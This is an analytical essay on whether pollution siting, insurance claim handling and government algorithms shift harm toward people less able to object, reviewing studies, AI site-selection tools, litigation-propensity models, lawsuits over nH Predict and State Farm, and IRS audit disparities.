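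Energy Justice Network believes the Cerrell report became a "Master Plan" for the industry. In its preface, the group says that only three of the 43 plants were completed, all in communities of color, and that almost every new group it has helped since 1984 fits the report's profile. But three plants are too few to establish a pattern, and groups that ask campaigners for help may not be typical of communities near waste sites. Some projects had also chosen their locations before Cerrell finished the report. The report shows that a state agency paid for advice on avoiding people who would resist, but it doesn't show that many developers followed that advice.

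### Michigan before and after people began to object

If companies choose sites to avoid opposition, poor and minority neighbourhoods should have become more attractive to them once opposition became common elsewhere. Few Americans worried about hazardous waste before the 1970s, but many more did by 1980, after news broke that a neighbourhood at Love Canal, New York, stood on buried chemical waste.

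Saha and Mohai (2005), in *Historical Context and Hazardous Waste Facility Siting*, looked for such a change among 23 commercial hazardous waste facilities operating in Michigan in 1989. They compared people living within a mile of each group of facilities with people elsewhere in the same metropolitan areas and counties. The table uses the census from the start of the decade in which each group opened.

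| Opened | Facilities | Nonwhite within a mile | Nonwhite elsewhere | Family income within a mile | Home values within a mile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 2 | under 1% | 12% | 11% higher | 5% lower |
| 1960s | 5 | about 1% | 14% | 4% lower | 10% lower |
| 1970s | 8 | 46% | 16% | 23% lower | 37% lower |
| 1980s | 8 | 53% | 22% | 38% lower | 52% lower |

Before 1970, the facilities went to overwhelmingly white neighbourhoods with fairly typical incomes. Afterwards they went to much poorer neighbourhoods, where the nonwhite share was more than twice that of the surrounding area.

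Saha and Mohai argue that the law contributed to the change. Local officials had previously approved waste facilities much like any other industrial building. A 1979 state law gave the decision to a state agency, which could override local opposition and had to approve any proposal that met the legal and technical requirements. Residents could comment for 45 days, but only after the agency issued a draft permit. They could also delay a project through appeals and lawsuits, which required lawyers, technical experts and money. Saha and Mohai cite research showing that affluent white communities in Michigan used such delays effectively in the 1980s. The new procedures gave all residents more formal rights, but were most useful to those who could afford lawyers and experts.

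The Michigan study comes closer than Hamilton's to a before-and-after test of the hypothesis, because the disparities appeared after opposition became more costly to companies. But during the same period, Detroit's factories were closing and its white residents were leaving, and five of the eight facilities from the 1980s opened inside the city. Saha and Mohai infer the effect of opposition from the timing and don't measure how hard residents fought each proposal. Their sample also omits older facilities that closed before 1989.

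Their prediction that all the disparities would grow in the 1980s failed. The gaps in income and home values grew, but the racial gap narrowed slightly. They suggest that minority communities were becoming better at resisting.

Research in other cities gives some support to this timing. Saha and Mohai describe a study of 56 hazardous waste sites in St. Louis, where Black residents were overrepresented near sites only after 1975. In the Houston area, five of eight waste facilities from the 1970s went to disproportionately Black neighbourhoods, while neither of the two from the 1950s did.

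### Why researchers disagree about the cause

Some national studies found no disparity. Anderton and colleagues reported in 1994 that neighbourhoods with hazardous waste facilities did not differ significantly from others in race or income. Like most early researchers, they compared areas that contained a facility with areas that did not. Their areas were census tracts, which are small districts defined by the Census Bureau.

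*Racial Inequality in the Distribution of Hazardous Waste* (Mohai and Saha, 2007) shows why comparing census tracts that contain a facility with tracts that don't can mislead. Nearly half of the country's hazardous waste facilities are within a quarter of a mile of the edge of their tract. People just across the boundary may live closer to the facility than most people in the tract, yet the comparison counts them as having no facility. Tracts with a facility also range from less than a tenth of a square mile to more than 7,500 square miles, so many people counted as living near a facility may live far from it.

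When Mohai and Saha measured distances, they found much larger racial disparities than earlier national studies had, so the null results are weak evidence that no disparity exists. But the disparities persisted after Mohai and Saha accounted for economic and political differences, which makes it harder to attribute them entirely to weak opposition, the explanation Hamilton's study might suggest. Discrimination in siting or housing could explain the remaining disparities, as could differences in the ability to resist that the political measures missed.

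Even an accurate map of who lives near a facility today does not show who lived there when it opened. A plant may make an area less pleasant, so that people who can afford to leave do so, house prices fall, and poorer people move in. Economists call this "coming to the nuisance", and it could leave the plant among people with little recourse even if the company had ignored opposition when choosing the site.

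Longitudinal studies use census data from around the time of siting to test whether the disparities were already there. In Los Angeles County, Pastor, Sadd and Hipp found that neighbourhoods receiving facilities in the 1970s and 1980s already had more minority residents and lower incomes than other neighbourhoods. The national results are less consistent. Saha and Mohai report that Been and Gupta found racial disparities at siting for facilities from the 1970s but not the 1980s, and poverty and housing disparities in both decades. Oakes and colleagues found no significant differences in race or poverty. Both national studies compared single census tracts, so they share the weakness Mohai and Saha identified. The longitudinal evidence suggests that people moving in later cannot explain all of the disparity, at least for facilities that opened after 1970.

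A disparity at the time of siting still doesn't prove that the company was avoiding opposition. Companies also want cheap land, transport links, and suppliers or similar firms nearby. Banzhaf cites research by Wolverton that found these are among the main influences on where firms locate. The same features can make an area cheap to live in, so a company could end up near poor residents without considering who lived there. Companies may also pay communities to accept a facility, and poorer communities may agree to smaller payments.

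Weak opposition can mean that residents mind pollution less or that they are less able to fight it. Banzhaf points out that if people resist in proportion to how much they want to avoid pollution, companies that build where opposition is weakest will put plants where residents mind least, given what they can afford. This resembles the efficiency argument for protecting some people less. That argument fails when some communities want to resist but find it harder to organize or to reach officials, as Cerrell thought poorer communities did.

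Banzhaf considered the link between pollution and poverty or race as well established as anything in social science, but wrote that researchers did not really understand what caused it. Differences in local opposition are a credible cause with some direct support, but the evidence does not show how much of the disparity they explain.

### What happens after residents win

Residents who defeat a proposed facility may push it somewhere else. Saha and Mohai argue that when affluent communities blocked facilities, those facilities became more likely to end up in poor and minority communities. They could not trace this in their data, which include facilities that opened but not proposals that failed.

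Cerrell's report describes some of those failures in California. Cities often responded to protests against a landfill by moving it to another part of the same community. But when San Diego tried to put a plant near National City and then in Chula Vista, opponents defeated it both times. Brisbane, a small city that had long taken San Francisco's rubbish, voted 907 to 337 against a plant that would have burned more of it.

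When opposition blocks a plant, the waste it would have handled still has to go somewhere. California was putting about 35 million tons a year into landfills, so blocking a new plant may have left people near existing landfills with a burden that the plant would have reduced. Opposition can also encourage companies to enlarge old facilities instead of opening new ones. No new commercial hazardous waste facility opened in Michigan between 1989 and Saha and Mohai's study, and Hamilton's data concern expansions. Counting only new sites would miss harm that shifts to existing ones.

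### How polluters respond to enforcement

Scrutiny can affect how a plant operates as well as where a company builds it. Banzhaf notes that regulators may find it easier to respond to complaints than to look for violations themselves. Plants near well-organized residents would then face stricter enforcement, and companies would have another reason to build where residents are less likely to complain.

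Good evidence shows that pollution responds to enforcement, though it compares days rather than neighbourhoods. Under the US Clean Air Act, some monitors measure air quality only every sixth day. Using satellite data, Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, found that the air was significantly worse on the other five days. The difference came from short-term cuts in pollution on monitored days, and was especially large when a city was at high risk of violating the standards. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate the cuts.

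Slashdot's *Poorly Devised Regulation Lets Firms Pollute With Abandon* (2021), a press account, reports that the average difference in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days was small, at 1.6%. It adds that when regulators retired a monitor, pollution on its former monitoring days rose to match the other days. A natural cause for the six-day pattern is therefore unlikely. The American Economic Association reports that the counties with the largest gaps tended to have wood product manufacturing and mining.

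Local governments may also avoid collecting unwelcome data. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether monitors shut down on days when local governments had issued alerts forecasting bad air. Among more than 1,300 monitors, they found clusters showing this kind of strategic behaviour in 14 metropolitan areas.

These studies support one premise of the hypothesis, that organizations respond to the risk of penalties by letting harm occur where nobody is measuring it. They do not show harm shifting toward people with less recourse, because the same residents breathe the air on monitored and unmonitored days.

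### Software that scores places by expected opposition

Companies now sell software that does part of what Cerrell proposed. Transect, which makes site-selection tools, launched Data Center Pulse in April 2026 to help developers see where communities are likely to oppose data centers. The software tracks local bans and restrictions, and uses AI to summarize thousands of news articles and identify influential supporters and opponents. It also collects material from X, Facebook groups and online petitions, and uses the numbers of likes, members and signatures to estimate the size of the opposition. It combines all this into a sentiment score for each county or smaller area and displays the scores on a coloured map, so developers can rule out hostile places before spending money on them. Transect claims in *Assess community sentiment in seconds* that this product and similar ones for solar,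 wind and battery projects predict how likely a community is to accept a project.

Competitors use similar methods. PVcase's *Data Center Community Sentiment Layer* describes an AI tool that analyzes news, local government records and meeting notes to give each county a favourability score. Learnewable's *New Report Shows the States Most (and Least) Friendly to Wind Development* describes a deep-learning model that scores every US county from –2 (very unfavourable) to +2 (very favourable). Heatmap, an energy and climate news outlet, sells forecasts of local support or opposition based on conditions in each county and zip code. It also offers developers information about each county's political, economic, demographic and environmental risks.

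These descriptions are direct evidence that developers can buy AI predictions of opposition. They are weak evidence that the predictions are accurate, because they come from the companies selling the software. They also do not show where customers later built, so they do not establish that the software has shifted harm toward anyone.

Whether siting software could steer polluting facilities toward places with the weakest opposition depends partly on how it treats a lack of protest. Suppose one county has a Facebook group with 4,000 members fighting a data center, and another has no local newspaper and no organized group. If the software treats a lack of protest as a favourable sign, it will send developers to the second county, even if its residents would object just as strongly once they heard about the project. PVcase offers separate maps of support and opposition, which could reduce this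 problem if developers looked for evidence that residents want a data center, not just for an absence of opposition. Choosing a place where residents have said yes is also a good way to avoid conflict and unwanted harm.

Forecasts based on an area's characteristics raise a different concern, because they can predict who will resist before anyone has spoken. If those characteristics include education, age or income, the forecast automates Cerrell's profile.

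Cerrell's profile would be a poor guide to where data centers face opposition today. Cerrell considered conservatives less likely to resist, but Heatmap reports growing opposition in Colleton County, South Carolina, a rural area that Donald Trump won by almost 20 points. A Caltech policy center, citing Heatmap's figures, reports that 25 data center projects were stopped in 2025, up from six in 2024, and that both urban Democratic counties and rural Republican ones have imposed moratoria. Heatmap also reports that the NAACP's Alabama chapter has opposed a proposed data center campus in Bessemer, a city that is 70% Black and already has major polluters.

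Opposition to data centers has also become much more common. Heatmap's *Americans Now Blame Data Centers for Their Rising Power Bills* (2026) reports that seven in ten Americans would oppose one near their home, up from four in ten nine months earlier. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) found that close to 20% are willing to support one locally. But people who dislike a project equally may differ in whether they can hire a lawyer or delay a permit. If a model learned to predict which projects opponents stop, rather than which they dislike, its predictions would reflect that difference.

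## Who is denied by insurers, who contests, and do insurers predict it?

Insurance tests the hypothesis more directly than the siting of waste plants does, because insurers decide individual cases and people can contest the decisions afterward. If minimizing liability shifts harm, wrongful denials should fall more heavily on people who rarely fight them, and insurers should be able to identify those people. Research on American insurers provides good evidence on who is denied and weaker evidence on who contests denials. All of this evidence is indirect, because no study of denials records what the insurer's software was trained to minimize. There is little direct evidence that insurers predict who will fight a decision and pay the others less.

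### Low-income patients receive more denials

Most private health plans in the United States must pay the full cost of recommended preventive care, such as cancer screening and contraception, but patients still receive bills when an insurer denies the claim. *Social Determinants of Health and Insurance Claim Denials for Preventive Care* (Hoagland, Yu and Horný, 2024) examined claims for 1.5 million privately insured patients between 2017 and 2020. Insurers denied 1.34% of the claims overall. The right-hand column of the table adjusts for the type of service, the patient's region, the insurer and the other characteristics listed.

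| Patients | Denied | Adjusted odds of denial |
|---|---|---|
| Household income of $100,000 or more | 1.02% | baseline |
| Household income under $30,000 | 2.11% | 43% higher |
| White | 1.13% | baseline |
| Black | 2.04% | 19% higher |
| Hispanic | 2.44% | 16% higher |
| Asian | 2.72% | 54% higher |
| College degree | 1.14% | baseline |
| High school or less | 1.79% | no significant difference |

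Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Comparing odds exaggerates differences in risk when an outcome is common, but at denial rates of 1% or 2%, odds and risk are almost equal. If a high-income patient has a 1.02% risk of denial, a patient with 43% higher odds has a risk of about 1.45%.

Adjustment changes the gaps between groups much more than the choice between odds and risk does. UMass Amherst's *Low-income Patients Experience Greatest Financial Burden From Health Insurance Claim Denials* reports an adjusted figure for low-income patients, who were 43% more likely to have claims denied, but an unadjusted one for minority patients, who were about twice as likely as white patients. Low-income patients also had about twice the denial rate of high-income patients before adjustment, and the gap for Black and Hispanic patients shrinks to less than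 a fifth after it.

Which figure is more useful depends on how harm might shift. Adjusting for the insurer removes any difference that arises because poorer patients are insured by companies that deny more claims. That makes sense when testing whether one insurer treats its own customers differently. But if companies with many low-income customers deny more claims because those customers seldom object, the adjustment hides part of the effect.

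Insurers' own coverage decisions account for more of the income gap in denials than billing mistakes do. Low-income patients had 53% higher odds of being denied on the grounds that the plan did not cover the service for their diagnosis, and 16% higher odds of being denied for a billing error, which often starts with the doctor's office. Insurers being tougher on people with less recourse could explain this pattern, but so could poorer people buying plans that cover less. Hoagland and colleagues could not compare different plans from the same insurer.

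The study also does not show how many denials were wrong. For example, an insurer that covers one wellness visit a year can properly refuse to pay in full for a second. Income, education and race were each missing for more than a quarter of visits, and the data company inferred some patients' race from their names and addresses. Hoagland and colleagues mention algorithmic claims processing as one possible source of discrimination, but they had no data on which insurers used it.

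Doctors and hospitals that serve poorer patients also receive more denials. In *Variation in medical claim denials*, Weinreb and Landon (2026) used 234 million claims from 2019 to compare "safety-net" providers with others. They defined safety-net providers as hospitals and clinicians in the top fifth for share of low-income patients.

| Type of claim | Provider | Denied at first | Denials eventually paid | Denied in the end |
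|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional services | Safety-net | 13.6% | 46.2% | 7.3% |
| Professional services | Other | 9.2% | 51.3% | 4.5% |
| Inpatient care | Safety-net | 18.3% | 64.0% | 6.6% |
| Inpatient care | Other | 14.7% | 70.7% | 4.3% |
| Outpatient care | Safety-net | 13.3% | 57.8% | 5.6% |
| Outpatient care | Other | 12.9% | 50.9% | 6.3% |

For professional services and inpatient care, safety-net providers faced more denials than other providers and recovered less of the money. For outpatient care, they won back more of their denied claims and had slightly better final results. The differences mostly persisted when Weinreb and Landon adjusted the comparison so that both groups had the same mix of private insurance, Medicaid and Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to traditional Medicare.

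Weinreb and Landon suggest four explanations. Safety-net providers may have fewer staff to prepare claims and contest denials, or less power to negotiate favourable contracts. Their patients move in and out of Medicaid, which causes confusion about who should pay. These providers may also submit more claims for services that are unnecessary or not covered. The first two explanations are consistent with the worry that harm shifts toward people with less recourse, though neither requires an insurer to single anyone out. The data don't include reasons for the denials, so they can't show which explanation is right.

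### Who contests a denial

In a second study, published in *Health Affairs* in 2025, Horný, Yu and Hoagland followed 51,299 denied claims from privately insured patients between 2017 and 2019 to see which were challenged. According to UMass Amherst, denials were less likely to be challenged when the patient's household income was below $50,000 than when the patient was richer, and the challenges were less likely to succeed, but the patient's education made no difference to either outcome.

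The gap in success rates was small. OR Manager (2025), a trade publication for surgical managers, reports that about a quarter of denials were challenged, and that successful challenges saved an average of $136, about 40% of the original cost.

The pattern was different for race. Minority patients' denials were challenged less often than white patients', but the challenges succeeded more often. Black and Hispanic patients still saved less on average. Horný and colleagues suggest that some minority patients may have contested only the most obvious mistakes. Insurers may also have made more mistakes in their cases, which would raise the success rate even if everyone used the same standard in deciding whether to contest a denial. The two explanations have opposite implications for how much harm went uncontested, and we can't tell from success rates which one applies.

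About two in five of the denials came from incorrect billing by the provider or processing errors by the insurer. Many contests are therefore more like fixing paperwork than arguing about whether a patient needs treatment. Correcting a billing code can reverse a denial even if nobody at the insurer made a poor decision.

The researchers also could not see who had started each challenge. Horný told the university that the team first imagined a patient phoning the insurer, then realized that providers often start the challenge, because collecting from one large company is easier than chasing many patients for small amounts. So a patient's recourse against an insurer depends partly on the billing department of the hospital that treated them. Horný and Hoagland (2026) write in *Health Insurance Claim Denials* that many providers lack the capacity to resubmit claims, which leaves the burden on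 the patient.

Dunn, Gottlieb and colleagues (2023), in *A Denial a Day Keeps the Doctor Away*, estimate that American physicians lose 18% of their Medicaid revenue to billing problems, compared with 4.7% of their Medicare revenue. These figures include both the money physicians never collect and the cost of trying to collect it.

An insurer could predict which denials would go unchallenged without knowing anything about patients, because every claim identifies the provider and the insurer already knows how often that provider has contested past denials. A model that used only the provider's record could still concentrate wrongful denials on low-income patients if the clinics they use rarely resubmit denied claims. No study has tested whether insurers use providers' records this way.

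Patients who do not appeal often say they did not know they could. A 2023 survey by the Commonwealth Fund, a health research foundation, found that over half of low-income adults who had not challenged a bill they received were unsure of their rights or did not know whom to contact (Gupta, 2024, *Unforeseen Health Care Bills and Coverage Denials by Health Insurers*). Yaver (2024), in *Rationing by Inconvenience*, draws on a survey of 1,340 adults and 110 interviews to argue that the appeals process itself deepens inequality because it is harder for some patients to get through than for others.

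The incentive to deny claims that nobody will contest is strongest when reversing a denial is cheap. Suppose an insurer denies a valid $400 claim. If nobody contests the denial, the insurer keeps the $400. If someone does, it pays the $400 it owed plus $20 to handle the challenge. The insurer gains an average of $295 per wrongful denial if 25% are contested, but only $1 if 95% are. Horný and Hoagland note that automation has sharply lowered the cost of denying claims that insurers later have to pay, and think this may be causing more denials in borderline cases. They also point out that denials have a legitimate function, since an insurer that paid every claim would have to charge higher premiums.

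### Why appeal figures disagree

Published figures for how often Americans appeal range from under 1% of denials to about half. Three of the reports come from KFF, a health policy research organization that analyzes data insurers must report to the government. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) covers prior authorization, where a doctor asks the insurer to approve a treatment in advance. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers bills for treatment patients have already had, under plans that individuals buy through the federal website HealthCare.gov. *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) uses figures for 2025 that large insurers had to publish for the first time. The Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect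 Americans* uses 2025 interviews with privately insured adults about denials in their household.

| Source | What the insurer denied | Appealed | Result of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| KFF, 2024 | Medicare Advantage, prior authorization | 11.5% | 80.7% fully or partly overturned |
| KFF, 2025 | Medicare Advantage, prior authorization | not published | 67% overturned |
| KFF, 2025 | Medicaid managed care, prior authorization | not published | 47% overturned |
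| KFF, 2025 | HealthCare.gov plans, prior authorization | not published | 43% overturned |
| KFF, 2024 | HealthCare.gov plans, bills after treatment | under 1% | 34% overturned |
| Commonwealth Fund, 2025 | Private insurance, prior authorization | about half | 30% approved, a quarter approved for different care |
| Commonwealth Fund, 2025 | Private insurance, bills after treatment | about half | 33% had the bill reduced or cancelled |

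Much of the disagreement comes from what each source counts as a denial. HealthCare.gov insurers denied about 85 million in-network claims in 2024, and a quarter of the reasons they gave were administrative, such as a duplicate claim or missing information. Many patients would never have heard about those administrative denials or owed anything because of them. The Commonwealth Fund asked people about denials of care that a doctor had recommended, and people are most likely to remember the denials that hurt them. Its respondents may also have counted a phone call as an appeal, while KFF's figure for HealthCare.gov covers only formal appeals to the insurer. The quarter of denials that were challenged in the *Health Affairs* study falls in between, because it includes claims that a provider corrected and resubmitted.

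The fall in the share of Medicare Advantage appeals that succeeded, from 80.7% in 2024 to 67% in 2025, probably overstates any real change because the two figures were calculated differently. The 2024 figure divides all successful appeals by all appeals, so companies that receive many appeals dominate it. Insurers did not have to publish the number of appeals for 2025, so KFF averaged the largest companies' percentages, weighted by membership. Kaiser, which overturned just 40% of denials on appeal, would have had almost no influence on the 2024 figure because its members appealed only 1.6% of denials that year, but it counts in proportion to its membership in the 2025 figure. The 2025 data also leave out smaller companies and urgent requests.

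These figures are not contest rates as defined here, because their denominators include people whose denials were correct. They also don't break appeals down by income or age, and a high overturn rate is weak evidence about the denials that nobody appealed. The figures matter to the hypothesis mainly because they show that most denials in the official data go uncontested, which leaves insurers plenty of room to save money on people who don't contest.

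### How a litigation-propensity model works

Predicting who will contest is more common in injury insurance, where the claimant is often a stranger whom the insurer's customer has hurt. Insurers pay several times as much, on average, when such a claimant has a lawyer. This is partly because people with serious injuries are more likely to hire one. But lawyers also negotiate higher payments, and the insurer must pay its own lawyers if the case goes to court, so knowing early who will hire a lawyer is worth money to the insurer.

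A developer trains a litigation-propensity model on claims the insurer has already closed. The inputs are facts that were on file in the first days after each accident. These might include the type of accident, the injured body part, the treatment, the claimant's age and address, the delay before the claimant reported the injury, and notes from the adjuster, the employee who investigates the claim and negotiates the payment. The training label is whether the claimant later hired a lawyer or sued. The model learns which early facts tend to precede that outcome and gives each new claim a score, such as a 35% chance that the claimant will hire a lawyer. It can revise the score as new notes arrive.

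Like other complaint-based labels, this one doesn't indicate whether the outcome was fair. Two claimants without lawyers get the same label even if one accepted a tenth of what the injury was worth and the other received full compensation.

The label also reflects how the insurer treated people in the past. If adjusters used to ignore calls from claimants with back injuries, many of those claimants will have hired lawyers, and the model will give new claimants with back injuries high scores. The score therefore predicts what a claimant will do if the insurer behaves as it did before, but doesn't directly predict how they would respond to a smaller offer. To find the smallest amount each claimant would accept, an insurer would need another model, trained on how similar people had responded to different offers.

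### The same score can bring better service or a lower offer

Software vendors promote these predictions as a way to avoid disputes. People often hire lawyers because nobody has returned their calls or explained what will happen next. If a score shows on the second day that a claimant is likely to hire one, an experienced adjuster can phone the claimant, pay the medical bills promptly and make a reasonable offer. The claimant gets the money sooner and does not give a third of it to a lawyer. Insurers and vendors describe this use openly, but their descriptions are marketing and do not show that claimants are better off.

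Experienced adjusters are scarce, though, like the reviewers in the earlier example, so the claimants least likely to complain may wait longest.

The harmful use is to offer less to people with low scores. Suppose a claim is worth $10,000 and every claimant would accept that amount. If the insurer instead offers $6,000, those who then hire a lawyer end up costing it $18,000 each, including legal fees, and the others accept. The low offer saves money if fewer than one claimant in three would hire a lawyer.

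Suppose also that the insurer has equal numbers of claimants in two groups, and that a low offer would lead 60% of the first group and 10% of the second to hire a lawyer. If the insurer cannot tell the groups apart, it expects 35% of all claimants to hire a lawyer after a low offer. Low offers would then cost an average of $10,200 per claim, so it offers everyone $10,000. With a score that accurately separates the groups, it still offers the first group $10,000 but offers the second $6,000, which saves an average of $2,800 per claimant in that group. Nine in ten claimants in the second group accept, receiving $4,000 less than their claim is worth. Without the score, they would have been offered the full $10,000 because the insurer could not distinguish them from the first group.

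The result changes if only 50% of the first group would hire a lawyer. The average is then 30%, and an insurer without a score would make low offers to everybody. Using the score would raise offers to the first group and leave offers to the second unchanged. People who seldom contest offers would then bear all the remaining underpayment, so their share of the harm would rise, but the score would make nobody worse off. Whether such a model harms people depends on what the insurer would have done without it.

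These figures are invented to illustrate an incentive. Public evidence that an insurer has used a litigation-propensity score to lower its offers is very hard to find. That is weak reassurance, because insurers keep the scores internal and claimants see only the offer.

### Colossus and claims optimization

The best-known software for valuing injury claims is Colossus, which insurers have used for decades. An adjuster enters the injuries, treatments and lasting effects, and the program converts them into a measure of severity and recommends a range of settlement amounts. Each insurer "tunes" the program with its own data to set how much money a given severity is worth in a particular region.

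Differences in recourse could affect Colossus's recommendations through its tuning. If an insurer tunes the program with past settlements, and claimants in one region accepted low offers because few of them had lawyers, the program will recommend low amounts for the next person injured there without having to predict what that person will do.

State regulators investigated how Allstate, one of the largest American car insurers, used Colossus. In 2010 Allstate agreed to pay $10 million and improve its oversight of the software, including its tuning. The settlement is good evidence that regulators wanted tighter control over how an insurer tunes such a program, but it did not establish that Allstate paid people less because they were unlikely to sue.

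Consumer advocates use the term "claims optimization" for basing a payment on what the claimant will accept instead of what the claim is worth. Its counterpart is price optimization, in which an insurer charges loyal customers more because they are unlikely to shop around. Several states have restricted price optimization on the grounds that premiums should reflect risk, but regulators have done less about claims. Bailey's *Insurance AI Under Fire for Alleged Racial Bias*, an article for the insurance comparison site Insurify, describes a 2021 letter from an advocacy group to the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which coordinates state regulators. The group challenged an AI model that some insurers use to evaluate claims, saying it relied on data biased against communities of color.

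The NAIC has since begun testing questions that regulators can use to examine how insurers govern their AI, and 12 states are taking part. According to Bailey, the project followed a survey in which 92% of health insurers said they used or planned to use AI, and nearly a third did not regularly test their models for bias. Bias tests usually compare racial or other protected groups. An insurer could pass such a test and still pay less to people of every race who seem unlikely to hire a lawyer, so regulators looking for claims optimization would have to ask about it specifically.

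### What the lawsuits allege and what courts have decided

Two class actions over insurers' algorithms may eventually reveal more. The first concerns nH Predict, a program from naviHealth, which UnitedHealth acquired. UnitedHealth uses it for patients who go to a skilled nursing facility, typically to recover after a hospital stay. In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, patients and their families allege that the company used the program to deny care that their Medicare Advantage plans had promised. Their 2023 complaint also alleged that UnitedHealth counted on very few patients appealing. This allegation is close to the hypothesis, but it concerns a low appeal rate among patients in general, not a prediction of which ones would appeal.

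No court has decided whether the allegations are true. The judge dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith proceed. Those two claims depend on whether UnitedHealth broke a written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make its decisions, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions, and the court left that question for later.

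The order cites a 2024 Senate report that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing suggests that these tools contributed to the increase, but the company may have changed other policies in the same period. The plaintiffs will also have to show that the extra denials breached their contracts.

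The documents that UnitedHealth must now hand over cover the program's development goals and expected benefits, the savings UnitedHealth projected from acquiring naviHealth, and how it evaluated and paid the staff who coordinated care. If anyone planned around the likelihood of appeals, these records might show it. But the court did not require UnitedHealth to produce the program's source code, rules or data, so the plaintiffs may never learn what its training rewarded.

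The case will not provide answers soon. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to ask to represent all affected patients, and the court expects the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. According to *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the two sides were still disputing in August whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence against the claim that customers had overpaid for their plans.

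In the second case, *Huskey v. State Farm*, Black homeowners allege that fraud-detection software subjected their claims to extra scrutiny. They rely on a survey of about 800 of the company's Black and white policyholders in the Midwest. Courthouse News reports that, according to the complaint, Black customers were 39% more likely to have to submit extra paperwork and 20% more likely to need more than three meetings with employees to settle a claim. State Farm denies discriminating.

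A judge let part of the case proceed in September 2023. Bloomberg Government's *State Farm Must Face Race Discrimination Suit Over Algorithms* (2023) quotes her finding that the plaintiffs "plausibly allege a connection" between the company's policy and the racial disparities. At that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation of the law, so the ruling is not evidence that the software is biased. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company* records that the court limited the first phase of evidence-gathering to the algorithms that separate straightforward claims from complex or possibly fraudulent ones. That phase had produced no public findings by February 2026, more than three years after the suit began.

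*Huskey* concerns predictions of fraud, not of lawsuits, and race is a poor proxy for access to legal recourse. The case is still relevant because extra paperwork is itself an obstacle. A homeowner who cannot take time off work for a fourth meeting may accept less or give up, and the insurer would save money on that claim even if its software had no information about who was likely to complain.

### Does a low predicted contest rate reduce what people receive?

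Nobody appears to have shown publicly that insurers offer less to people they predict won't contest. That would require an insurer's prediction scores, its first offers, and an independent estimate of what each claim was worth. Settlement amounts alone would not be enough, because people with minor injuries are both less likely to hire a lawyer and entitled to less. Health claims data show which denials were reversed, but not whether the insurer expected a challenge.

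Some evidence supports a weaker claim, that insurers respond to the prospect of someone checking their decisions. When a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. Medicaid managed care and HealthCare.gov plans have no automatic outside medical review. According to KFF, the federal health department's inspector general has suggested that automatic review encourages Medicare Advantage insurers to look more carefully at the first appeal, which may help explain why they overturn 67% of denials at that stage, compared with 47% and 43% in the other two markets.

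The comparison is rough because the three markets cover different patients and treatments, and it includes only people who have already appealed. A Medicare Advantage patient who accepts the first denial gets no outside review, and about 88% of first denials in that program were not appealed in 2024.

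## What have audits of government algorithms found?

Government agencies rarely set out to minimize lawsuits or appeals. They more often use algorithms to find as many errors of a certain kind as possible, recover the most money, or keep costs down. These goals can still favour cases in which the person doesn't challenge the agency, because a case takes less staff time when nobody replies, and the agency keeps whatever it has withheld or claimed.

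Outsiders know more about government algorithms than about insurers' software because researchers, inspectors and courts have obtained agencies' records. These records show what the systems did and whom they affected, but they are only indirect evidence on the hypothesis, because none shows an agency training a system to reduce appeals or complaints.

### Whom the US tax agency audits

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2025) examined 148 million American tax returns for 2014 and the 780,000 audits that followed. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not record race, so the researchers estimated it from names and addresses. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

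Most of the gap arose among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a tax credit for low- and middle-income workers. Black taxpayers claim it more often, but even among claimants, the IRS audited Black people about three to four times as often as others. A largely automated process selects these returns for audit without using race as an input. Among claimants who had underreported their taxes by similar amounts, the IRS still audited Black people more, so differences in unpaid tax could not explain the gap.

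To look for the cause, Elzayn and colleagues simulated other ways of choosing the same number of claimants to audit. They used about 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers, which measured how much tax people owed even when the IRS had no reason to suspect them. One simulated objective was to find the largest overclaims of refundable credits, which the government pays even to people who owe no tax. This resembles the published aim of the IRS's main program for auditing claimants. The other objective was to find the most underreported tax from any source. They simulated each objective once with a model's predictions and once with the true amounts, which no agency could know in advance. The table uses their lower estimate of the racial gap.

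| How claimants are chosen | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Average underreporting per audited return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% | not simulated |
| Overclaimed credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| Overclaimed credits, true amounts | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| All underreported tax, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| All underreported tax, true amounts | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |

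The racial gap reverses when audits target total underreported tax instead of overclaimed credits. Large overclaims usually involve a child whom the taxpayer was not entitled to claim, and this mistake is more common among Black claimants. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that marriage rates contribute, because someone who helps raise an unmarried partner's child often can't claim that child. The largest amounts of underreported tax come from people who hide so much business income that they appear to qualify for the credit, and these people are disproportionately not Black.

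The objective explains only part of the gap. Selecting returns by the true amount of overclaimed credits would produce a gap of about one percentage point, roughly half the actual one. Prediction errors may account for much of the rest. The IRS uses birth records to check whether a taxpayer is related to a child, and the father's details are missing for 54% of children on Black claimants' returns, compared with 37% on others. An eligible Black father is therefore more likely to look suspicious.

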